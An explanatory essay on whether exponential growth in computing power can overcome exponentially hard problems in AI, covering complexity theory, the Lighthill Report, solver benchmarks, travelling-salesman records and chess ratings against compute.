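# Moore's Law and AI: can growing computing power keep up with exponentially hard problems?

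## The argument and its terms

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It has long encouraged the hope that future hardware will solve problems that today's artificial intelligence (AI) programs cannot. There is an old argument that it mostly will not, because many of the problems that interest AI researchers become harder so steeply as they grow that a machine a thousand times faster can solve only slightly larger versions of them. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the mathematician James Lighthill gave an early version of the argument in 1973, and the computer scientist Michael Rabin gave a sharper one in 1974.

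In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many of the problems that an AI system must solve take exponential time: each unit added to the size of the problem multiplies the work by a fixed factor.
2. Hardware of a given size improves only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the time elapsed.
3. Faster machines therefore solve only slightly larger problems.
4. Faster machines will therefore not bring general AI, a system able to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle.

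Step 3 follows from the premises by arithmetic. Step 4 also depends on the assumption that general AI requires solving large instances of the problems in step 1. People who make the argument usually leave this assumption unstated.

### Work and size

Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A faster machine performs more FLOP in an hour, and so do many slower machines running together.

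The size of a problem, written n, might be the number of moves a chess program looks ahead, cities on a delivery route, or variables in a logical formula. In *Computers and Intractability*, the classic textbook on hard problems, Garey and Johnson (1979) define size precisely as the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. They rate an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, by the longest time it needs on any problem of each size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and in exponential time if it grows like 2ⁿ or 10ⁿ. Garey and Johnson use "exponential" more loosely, for any running time that no polynomial can bound. The distinction goes back at least to John von Neumann, who recognised it in 1953, according to Princeton University's *Intractability*. Jack Edmonds later called polynomial algorithms "good algorithms".

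Garey and Johnson calculate running times for a computer that takes one microsecond per step. On a problem of size 60, an algorithm that needs n³ steps finishes in about a fifth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 366 centuries. Exponential algorithms can still be practical on small problems. At size 20, the 2ⁿ algorithm takes one second, which is faster than the 3.2 seconds an n⁵ algorithm needs.

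The ratings also describe the worst case. A label of 2ⁿ means that at least one problem of size n takes that long, but most others may take far less time. Garey and Johnson give the example of the simplex method, a standard procedure for allocating limited resources. Its worst case is exponential, but it has been impressively fast in practice. They thought such exceptions were rare.

### What Moore claimed

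Gordon Moore's first projection, made while he ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making it, but crowded chips fail more often in manufacture, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the projection on a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964.

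Moore's projection held up well enough over the next decade, and in 1975, by then at Intel, he broke the growth down into its causes. Annual doubling since 1959 had increased the number of components on a chip about 65,000 times. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly the packing of working components into area that earlier chips had wasted. He expected chips to go on growing and lines to go on shrinking, but thought cleverness could add only perhaps another factor of four. He therefore suggested that by the end of the 1970s the doubling might take two years. The two-year version is the one in general use today, and Intel's *Press Kit* adds the condition that cost should barely rise.

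In both papers Moore counted components, but the argument about AI concerns calculations. Connecting the two requires assuming that twice the transistors will do twice the work in the same time for about the same money. Popular accounts of Moore's Law often leave this assumption unstated and describe a doubling of computer speed, sometimes every 18 months.

### Exponential in size, exponential in time

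Both sides of this dispute use the word "exponential", but they apply it to different things. The work needed to solve a search problem can grow exponentially with the problem's size, doubling with each added variable. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially with time, doubling every two years. If computing power doubles at the same rate, the largest such problem a computer can solve in a fixed time grows only linearly, by one variable every two years.

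To see this, let C₀ be the number of operations that a machine can perform in an hour today, and let compute double every T years. After t years the machine can perform C₀ × 2^(t/T) operations in the hour. If a problem of size n takes bⁿ operations, the largest problem it can finish satisfies

bⁿ = C₀ × 2^(t/T).

Taking logarithms to the base b gives

n = log_b(C₀) + (t/T) × log_b(2).

The first term is fixed. The second rises in proportion to time, so every T years add log_b(2) to the solvable size, no matter how fast the machine has already become. For a problem that takes nᵏ operations, the same steps give

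n = C₀^(1/k) × 2^(t/(kT)),

and here every T years multiply the solvable size by 2^(1/k). That growth is itself exponential, only slower than the growth of the hardware.

In the table below, T is two years, and each row starts with a machine that can solve problems up to size 30 in one hour. Its compute grows about a thousandfold over 20 years and about a millionfold over 40.

| Operations for size n | Change every 2 years | Size now | After 20 years | After 40 years |
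|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ (b = 2) | add 1 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 10ⁿ (b = 10) | add 0.30 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| n³ (k = 3) | multiply by 1.26 | 30 | 302 | 3,048 |

Satisfiability, a real problem that chip designers constantly need to solve, shows the same pattern. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps for n variables. In the textbook chapter *NP-complete problems*, Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani work out how many variables this method could have handled in an hour: 25 in 1975, 31 in 1985, 38 in 1995 and about 45 in the mid-2000s. They assume that computing speed doubles every 18 months, so handling one more variable in the same hour takes another 18 months of progress. By contrast, an algorithm that needs n² steps could have handled problems ten times larger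 each decade, and even one that needs n⁶ steps could have handled problems more than twice as large.

They conclude from their figures that Moore's Law makes good algorithms more valuable, because faster chips make much larger problems solvable only when the algorithm is efficient. A programmer who keeps an inefficient algorithm and waits for better hardware will not be able to solve much larger problems.

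The formula also shows that step 3 does not depend on premise 2. The derivation assumed that hardware improves exponentially and indefinitely, and the solvable problem size still grew only linearly. If compute grew only polynomially, as a fixed power m of the elapsed time t, the solvable size would grow as m × log_b(t), and each new unit of size would take longer to reach than the last. Premise 2 makes the conclusion harsher, but rejecting it by pointing to decades of steady doubling is not enough to answer the argument.

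The other consequence is that hardware and ideas affect different parts of the formula. Imagine a game with a branching factor of 10, meaning an average of ten choices at every step. A machine that can examine a trillion positions can look 12 steps ahead, and a machine a thousand times faster can look 15 steps ahead. If the first machine is given a heuristic, a rule of thumb that lets it skip most possibilities, and has only three choices to examine at each step, it can look 25 steps ahead. Faster hardware adds to the reach of a search, while a lower branching factor multiplies it, when the problem is a combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities that a search must consider. Much of what premise 1 leaves open is therefore whether good heuristics exist for the problems that matter.

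### Versions of the argument

Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer, makes the argument in its simplest form in Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*. He imagines a computer that needs a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. A computer twice as fast could search 100,001 bits in the same year, spending half the time on cases where the new bit is zero and half on cases where it is one. Forty doublings would make the computer more than a trillion times faster but extend the search to only 100,040 bits. A trillion computers running in parallel would do no better.

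The arithmetic is right and matches the b = 2 row of the table, but the starting figure makes the gain look smaller than it need be. No computer could try all the settings of 100,000 bits in a year, or in any other realistic length of time. If we start instead from the 45 variables of the satisfiability example, forty doublings nearly double the size of the problem. Marks relies on premise 1 in its strongest form, in which the only method is to try everything. He also applies it to the training of deep learning systems, where it fits badly because deep learning never tries all the combinations. It adjusts the many numerical settings of a neural network, a web of simple computing units, in small steps that each reduce the network's errors on examples. Marks also doubts that exponential growth in computing can last, which is related to premise 2, but his final ground is that human creativity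 cannot be computed at all, in which case the speed of computers would not matter.

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Curry Guinn (2020) assumes for the sake of argument that Moore's Law continues, despite signs that it is failing. He argues that exponential growth in computing power may still produce only linear growth in intelligence. He takes the purpose of intelligence to be predicting the future and planning for it, and he offers two reasons why prediction improves so slowly.

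The first is chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to their starting conditions. Guinn's simplest example squares a number, subtracts 1.9 and repeats. If an observer knows the starting value to within one ten-billionth, the forecast holds for 49 steps before it is off by more than half. Knowing the starting value a million times more accurately extends that to 74 steps. The length of the forecast again grows with the logarithm, since each extra step requires multiplying the precision by a fixed factor. But the limit in this example is the accuracy of measurement, which a faster processor does not improve. Chaos would limit every forecaster even with unlimited computing power, so it gives little support to premise 1, which is about the amount of calculation.

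His second reason is the combinatorial explosion, which he tested with the chess program Stockfish. He had it choose moves in 100 middle-game positions after examining more and more possible positions, up to a reference search of 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. Stockfish was as likely to choose one of the reference search's top moves after 2²³ positions as after 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many. Past about half a million positions, each doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

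That is a small example of step 3. Guinn then weakens step 4 by conceding that small advantages can have large effects. He estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60–70% of the games. A trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate a market. He expects machines to displace many workers by being 3% better at a job, but doubts that they will ever be vastly more intelligent than people.

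In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh disputes a narrower idea, that AI will one day improve itself in a runaway process. The writer Ramez Naam has also argued against it on the grounds of growing difficulty. Walsh writes that exponential improvement is no match for computational complexity, and his example is work that grows faster than exponentially. The delivery route is such a case if the only method is to try every order of the cities. Going from 100 cities to 101 then multiplies the number of routes by 100, and hardware that doubles in power every two years would take about 13 years to make up the difference. Walsh adds that these are worst cases and that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case, though he thinks heuristics have limits too.

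Walsh accepts much of steps 1 to 3, yet he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. These views are consistent, because the human brain is also a physical system that can do only a limited amount of calculation, and people plan journeys and prove theorems without checking every possibility. General intelligence cannot require exact answers to huge exponential problems, since people do not produce those either. This makes the unstated assumption behind step 4 the weakest part of the argument as usually given.

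The columnist John Naughton raises a different objection in *Blind faith in Moore's Law sometimes leads to dead ends*. When current AI fails at some task, he writes, its defenders reply that Moore's Law will eventually supply the computing power. He grants that they are sometimes right, but objects that some problems are almost certainly not computable, so no machine will solve them however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Naughton thus replaces premise 1 with a stronger claim about fewer problems, which makes growth rates irrelevant to his argument. Walsh also mentions undecidable problems. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, accepts that they will stay undecidable but argues that a system need not solve them to count as superintelligent,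 since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

None of these writers disputes that, for exponentially hard problems, the size of problem a computer can solve grows only with the logarithm of computing power. They disagree about how hard the problems that AI must solve are in practice, how fast compute grows, and how much a small gain in problem size is worth. Whether the argument succeeds depends on these three questions of fact.

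## Which AI problems are exponentially hard

Scientists already disagreed in 1972 about how hard AI's problems are in practice. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey early in 1973 with replies from other scientists, a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

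### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill found most AI researchers disappointed with the field's first 25 years. Speaking as a mathematician, he named one general cause, their failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He applied the idea to stored knowledge. A program that organises itself around a large store of facts has to consider possible groups of those facts, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the store. Twenty facts can form about a million groups, and thirty about a billion.

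Lighthill drew his examples from across the field. Programs that learned to recognise words from successive speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. In theorem proving, researchers had hoped to run the general procedures of mathematical logic on a computer, but Lighthill reported that the combinatorial explosion had rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful machines, which is step 3 of the hardware argument. Terry Winograd's much-admired program conversed in English about blocks on a table, but it needed a large computer and still ran slowly, and Lighthill expected the explosion to prevent its extension to a much wider subject.

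Some programs did work well, such as Dendral, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. Lighthill credited such successes to the detailed human knowledge that programmers had put in. He called methods that relied on this knowledge heuristic and saw the dependence on them as a setback for AI, since the intelligence was human. He concluded that a general system that could learn over a large body of knowledge was an unrealistic hope for the 20th century.

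The survey did a good deal of damage. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly disappeared. He also cites research by Jon Agar indicating that the Council had steered Lighthill fairly strongly toward the findings it expected.

John McCarthy of Stanford answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply the Council printed, thought the explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument against basic AI research. Sutherland agreed that no computer could search every path, but he thought nobody could yet know what good heuristics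 would achieve. He conceded that the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics was still unsolved, though he thought progress was speeding up.

Lighthill's forecast for the 20th century held up, but two of the failures he cited, speech recognition and machine translation, became everyday products after programs began to learn statistical patterns from large collections of examples. The combinatorial explosion had affected particular methods of doing these tasks, and other methods avoided it. Showing that a task is hard for every method requires a mathematical proof, and computer scientists were just beginning to produce such proofs when he wrote.

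### What a hardness proof covers

The proofs rest on the distinction between solving a problem and checking an answer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a program only has to read through the formula to check whether a proposed set of values for the variables makes it true. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as satisfiability, is called NP-complete.

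To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, a mathematician takes one already known to be NP-hard and shows how to rewrite it quickly as the new one. A simple example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. According to the encyclopaedia article *Travelling salesman problem*, Richard Karp proved in 1972 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of roads allows a round trip that visits each town exactly once. This becomes a salesman problem if the distance between two towns is set to 1 when a road joins them and 2 when none does. The shortest tour of n towns then has length n exactly when the round trip exists. A fast method for the salesman problem would therefore answer Karp's question quickly too.

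Planning, the search for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, is also NP-hard in its general form, and probably harder than anything in NP. One reason is that some plans are too long to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs from one peg to another takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 60 discs, that is more than a billion billion moves, although a few lines of instructions can generate them all.

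An NP-hardness proof applies only to methods that give the exact answer for every instance of a problem, meaning every particular formula or list of cities. It doesn't cover a method that fails on a few strange instances or returns a route 1% too long. If P and NP are different, NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time, though that could still be less than exponential. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Premise 1 of the hardware argument, that many AI problems take exponential time, is therefore a widely held conjecture about worst cases.

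### Training a three-node network

Training neural networks is hard in the same sense. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with only three nodes is NP-complete. Two of the nodes receive n inputs each, and the third combines their outputs. Every node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the correct answer for every example in a given list. Geometrically, each of the first two nodes divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, and the question is whether two such boundaries can sort the examples.

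Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, because they stop when the network is good enough and don't check whether better weights exist. Their standard method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Each step takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples used, which is polynomial.

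Blum and Rivest also fixed the size of the network in advance and required it to make no errors. An engineer whose network is too small to learn the examples can add nodes, and Blum and Rivest described a case in which a more powerful representation made training easier. Their proof applies to nodes that switch abruptly, and they left open the case of nodes with smooth outputs. Smooth nodes suit gradient descent better because a small change in a weight produces a small change in the error.

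*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes gradient-based training as a heuristic. The case for using it is that it has usually found good weights, but there is no general guarantee that it will. This matters for the argument about Moore's Law because training, the central computation of modern AI, is NP-hard in its exact form, which nobody performs.

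### Ways round the worst case

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the general case against premise 1 in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which is mainly a reply to Ramez Naam. He argues that people who apply complexity theory to AI tend to forget the conditions attached to its theorems, and he lists ways around the limits those theorems set. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines would only need better heuristics than ours to outdo people, even if those heuristics are imperfect.

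The most helpful fact about exponentially hard problems is that the instances people care about are often much easier than the worst ones. Finding the shortest route through even 50 stops by trying every one is hopeless, however fast the computer. But in the University of Waterloo's *US50K*, William Cook and three colleagues found a walking tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States and proved that no shorter one exists.

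They found upper and lower limits on the length of the shortest tour. A heuristic search produced good tours, and the length of the best one was the upper limit. To get a lower limit, they solved an easier problem in which the salesman can split in half and take two roads at once. They then added rules that excluded more and more of these impossible tours, which raised the lower limit. When progress stalled, they divided the tours into those that visit two chosen stops in a row and those that do not, and treated each group separately.

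Before the researchers divided the problem into subproblems, the best tour was 350,201,525 metres long, only 25,299 metres (0.007%) above the lower limit. They then processed 830,505 subproblems without finding a shorter tour. The search only proved that the heuristic had already found the best answer. In total, the computation took 178.9 years of processor time.

The computer time needed for such proofs still climbs steeply. The same team needed 0.8 years of it to solve a tour of 24,727 British pubs. For a later tour of 49,687 pubs, Cook, Espinoza and colleagues report 250 years. Doubling the number of stops multiplied the work by about 300. If the growth is exponential, each additional pub multiplied the work by only about 1.0002, but a polynomial of roughly the eighth power would fit the two figures just as well. Two runs are too few to tell which is right, particularly as the team developed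 new algorithms in between. Either way, the work grew far more slowly than if it had doubled with each additional pub.

Better algorithms have since brought further progress. In late 2024, Cook and Keld Helsgaun found a better way to combine their two programs, and Cook then returned to the problem of finding the shortest walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars, according to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Korea tour*. The university's *korea81998* announces the result, a 178-day tour with a proof that it is the shortest.

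Special structure can make a large instance easier than its size suggests. Branwen mentions an exact solution for 85,900 cities, and the University of Waterloo confirms that David Applegate and colleagues found it in 2006. The "cities" are points from a computer-chip application, many of them arranged in straight lines, and distances are measured directly from point to point. The whole computation still took roughly 136 years of processor time, but its final phase needed only 1,239 subproblems, compared with 830,505 for the historic-sites instance, which has far fewer points.

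Approximation can handle even larger problems when people don't need a perfect answer. Branwen's other example is a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which he dates to 2007. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* supports the figure but dates the tour to October 2011. The lower limit on the tour's length does date from June 2007, but the best tour known then was about 0.067% above it. Yuichi Nagata found the current record tour in October 2025, and it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. It could be much closer, because nobody has improved the lower limit since 2007.

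Approximate answers can also be hard to find. Suppose the proof that turned Karp's question into a salesman problem gave each missing road a length of a trillion instead of 2. Even a very rough approximation would then reveal whether the round trip exists, so guaranteeing an approximation for arbitrary distances is as hard as finding an exact answer. Approximation is easier with real geography because a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route.

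Randomness can reduce the growth rate. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published an algorithm for satisfiability formulas whose clauses, the conditions that must all hold, contain at most three variables each. It starts by giving the n variables random values. While some clause is false, it picks one of that clause's variables at random and flips its value, and after 3n flips it starts again. If a solution exists, each run finds it with a probability of roughly (3/4)ⁿ, so about (4/3)ⁿ runs are enough, compared with 2ⁿ trials to check every combination of values. The number of trials needed to check every combination for 45 variables is enough to handle about 108 variables with Schöning's algorithm. The work is still exponential, but each doubling of compute adds 2.4 variables instead of one. A long series of failures makes it very probable, but not certain, that no solution exists.

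It may also be possible to replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot is worse than a human worker at finding its way by sight, but as Branwen notes, the owner can put barcodes on the floor for the robot to read its position from. This works only where someone controls the surroundings, so a robot in a stranger's kitchen would still need to find its way by sight.

### Better algorithms or faster machines

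If heuristics never improved, the size of the problems we could solve would still depend on how quickly hardware improved. Several researchers have tested this by measuring progress in heuristics and hardware separately. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran satisfiability solvers from 1996–2003 and 2016–2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 computer with Intel Xeon processors. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table shows the average number of formulas they solved.

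| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Three new solvers | 94 | 191 |

Two decades of hardware progress raised the number of formulas solved by 27, two decades of algorithmic progress raised it by 41, and both together raised it by 138. If we instead count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved, old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old one tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The new computer helped some solvers much more than others. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 formulas to only 76, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

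Much of the improvement in these solvers comes from learning from failed guesses. Earlier programs guessed a value for one variable, followed the consequences, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. A modern solver also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a clause that rules out that combination everywhere in the search. The old solvers in the table already used some of these techniques. Three other old solvers in the experiment, Relsat, Satz and SATO, each solved fewer than 20 formulas on the 2019 computer.

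Fichte and colleagues wanted formulas that would fit on the old computer and still challenge the new solvers. A different set could have changed the relative gains from the new solvers and the new computer. The new solvers on the new computer came close to solving all 200 formulas, so the table probably understates the combined gain.

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when all costs and limits are simple sums, as in blending fuels or assigning freight. If some quantities must be whole numbers, such as aircraft, the problem becomes mixed-integer programming, which is NP-hard. Ordinary linear programming can be solved in polynomial time, but the theory has been a poor guide to practice here too. The ellipsoid method, the first polynomial method for linear programming, has never performed satisfactorily on real computers, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász*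 (2023). The simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case but remains in everyday use.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver of each period for each problem. On problems that both generations could finish within a day, the new solvers were about nine times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. Hardware improved too, and unchanged old code ran about 20 times faster on a new machine than on an old one. A typical mixed-integer problem therefore takes about a thousandth of the time it took two decades earlier, and better algorithms account for more of that gain than faster chips do.

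Those averages leave out the biggest change, which is on problems the old solvers could not solve. In one standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those. Koch and colleagues decline to convert this into a speed-up factor, because it could be anything from 37 to more than 8,000 depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure they chose.

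Koch and colleagues also found direct evidence for step 3. Only 14 of their test problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so giving an old solver twelve times as much computation let it solve very few more problems. They conclude that faster hardware does little to change which problems are solvable. New algorithms almost always account for the step from unsolved to solved, they write, and faster hardware then makes solving the problem routine.

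Their results are biased in both directions. Developers tune new solvers on the same collections that researchers use for testing, which makes the new solvers look better than they are. But leaving out problems that the old solvers could not finish hides the largest gains. Five problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved despite considerable effort, and each new idea seemed to help with a smaller share of problems than the one before.

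Other studies give much larger figures. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solver software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, with the hardware held fixed. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimated software gain of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015, and a hardware gain of 570,000 times from 1993 to 2015. The software figures include the 1990s, when one release with new cutting-plane techniques made a solver almost ten times faster. The hardware figure needs more caution, because doubling every two years for 22 years gives a factor of only about 2,000. The estimate must therefore include much more than Moore's Law, and it doesn't show how much an ordinary user gained.

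Progress in hardware and progress in algorithms are also hard to separate completely. In 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, which now run most AI, because those chips suited a different kind of arithmetic. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a linear-programming solver designed for them, so a new algorithm can now use hardware that the older ones could not. Across the wider field, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), earlier studies put algorithmic gains roughly on a par with hardware gains.

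This progress has greatly expanded the range of problems that people can solve in practice, although the worst cases of NP-hard problems are as hard as they were in 1972. Premise 1 is plausible for exact methods that must never fail, but it poorly describes most of what AI systems do.

### What stays out of reach

For some problems, none of these escapes works, and the clearest example is breaking a sound cipher. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. Forty doublings of its speed, or 80 years of Moore's Law, would cut that to about ten years. The cipher's designer could cancel those doublings by making the key 40 bits longer.

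Heuristics do not help find a cipher's key because the designers have deliberately removed anything a heuristic could use. In route planning, a tour close to the best is nearly as good, and small changes can improve it step by step. A key with one wrong bit produces output as meaningless as a key with every bit wrong, so there is no way to tell whether a search is getting closer. Typical keys also have to be as hard to find as the worst ones. P ≠ NP would not guarantee this, and confidence in ciphers rests largely on decades of failed attempts to break them.

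Even here, an attacker may be able to change the problem to one that doesn't require searching through the keys. Branwen points to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail, stole private keys and exploited software bugs.

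## More computing power in chess, Go and mathematics

Chess has far too many possible games for any computer to examine, just as a cipher has too many keys. But a chess program can tell a good position from a bad one long before the game ends, so it can use extra computing power to play better. Ratings for chess programs go back to 1957, which makes chess one of the best places to measure how much more computing power improves performance.

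### The cost of looking further ahead

A chess program searches a tree of positions. It starts from the position on the board and tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on down to a chosen depth. It scores the final positions, in the simplest case by counting the pieces on each side. Then it works backwards through the tree, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This gives a score for each move it can make now, and it plays the one with the highest.

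A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move (a move by one side) further ahead takes 35 times as much work. That requires 5.1 doublings of computing power, or about ten years of Moore's Law.

Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that its first candidate move leads to an even game at worst. It then finds that one of the opponent's replies to the second move wins the program's queen. It can drop the second move without checking the other replies, because they cannot make it better than the first. Alpha-beta pruning applies this rule throughout the tree and always finds the same best score as the full search. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. To look d half-moves ahead, the program needs to score only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions if it always tries the best move first, but it saves nothing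 if it always tries the best move last.

| Half-moves ahead | Positions to score without pruning | With perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

With perfect pruning, searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by about 5.9 on average, the square root of 35. That requires 2.6 doublings of computing power, or about five years of Moore's Law. The work still grows exponentially, but the same machine can look almost twice as far ahead as it could without pruning.

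### Deep Blue

When Lighthill complained that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur, McCarthy replied that master-level play would need more than better tree search. Programs would have to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas", and probably also break a position into parts and analyse them separately. He was certain that a successful Go program would have to analyse positions in parts. But he also reported that chess programs usually went wrong by failing to examine a line of play, and seldom by misjudging the position at the end of it. A fast enough machine can correct the first kind of error by examining more lines.

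IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It had 480 special-purpose chess processors and could examine 200 million positions a second, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion positions, enough to look about seven half-moves ahead without pruning and 13 with perfect pruning. Deep Blue also relied on much chess knowledge from human experts, but its designers did not need a new theory of chess. They had planned the hardware using a rule of thumb that a machine ten times faster would gain 200 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

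One match victory did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* says computers surpassed the best human player in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. That was about 49 years after the first complete chess program.

### Sixty years of ratings

Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each year, on average, programs used 38% more computing power and gained 37.6 Elo points. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, close to the rule the Deep Blue team had used. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

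In chess, computing power grew 38% a year, or about 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth corresponds to about 34 points a year, most of the observed gain. In Go, where usable data begin in 1990, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in playing strength.

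Compute and ratings both rose for six decades, and two quantities that rise steadily will correlate closely even if neither causes the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using changes in compute and ratings instead of their levels. The effect in Go held up fairly well, at 209 rating points per tenfold increase in compute. In chess it shrank to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and compute accounted for only 3% of the variation. They note that this is a demanding test because it requires programmers to take advantage of new hardware immediately. Their main evidence for causation is engineers' own experiments and the hundreds of millions of dollars that people spent on larger machines, believing they would help.

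More compute helps a given chess program play better, but it is much less certain that compute accounts for 88% of the progress, because software was improving over the same years. Thompson and colleagues mention an experiment suggesting that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100-megahertz chip of the kind sold for personal computers in 1994. Better software could thus have replaced Deep Blue's supercomputer, which is hard to reconcile with everything except compute contributing only 12%. They concede in their conclusion that the share they assign to compute includes the new algorithms needed to use it.

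They measure computing power in chess by positions per second, which adds to the difficulty because it counts a quick check of a position the same as a careful evaluation. Stockfish, the program that Guinn tested, began using a neural network to evaluate positions in version 12. In a test in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), version 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second and version 12 about 4.6 million. By this measure the newer version had less computing power, even though it did more calculation on each position and evaluated some critical ones better.

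### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used a graph of chess ratings to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential improvements in the designer will produce only steady improvements in the designs. Felten thought this plausible but did not claim to know it.

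Some readers objected that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. A player rated D points above an opponent has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1 in their favour, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

We can put the result for chess into this formula. If one program has r times as much compute as another, its expected lead is 242 × log₁₀(r) points, so the odds in its favour are

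10^(242 × log₁₀(r)/400) = r^0.6, approximately.

Ten times the compute gives odds of winning of about four to one. Elo therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the odds follow a power law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same relationship in programs that learned to play Connect Four and Pentago.

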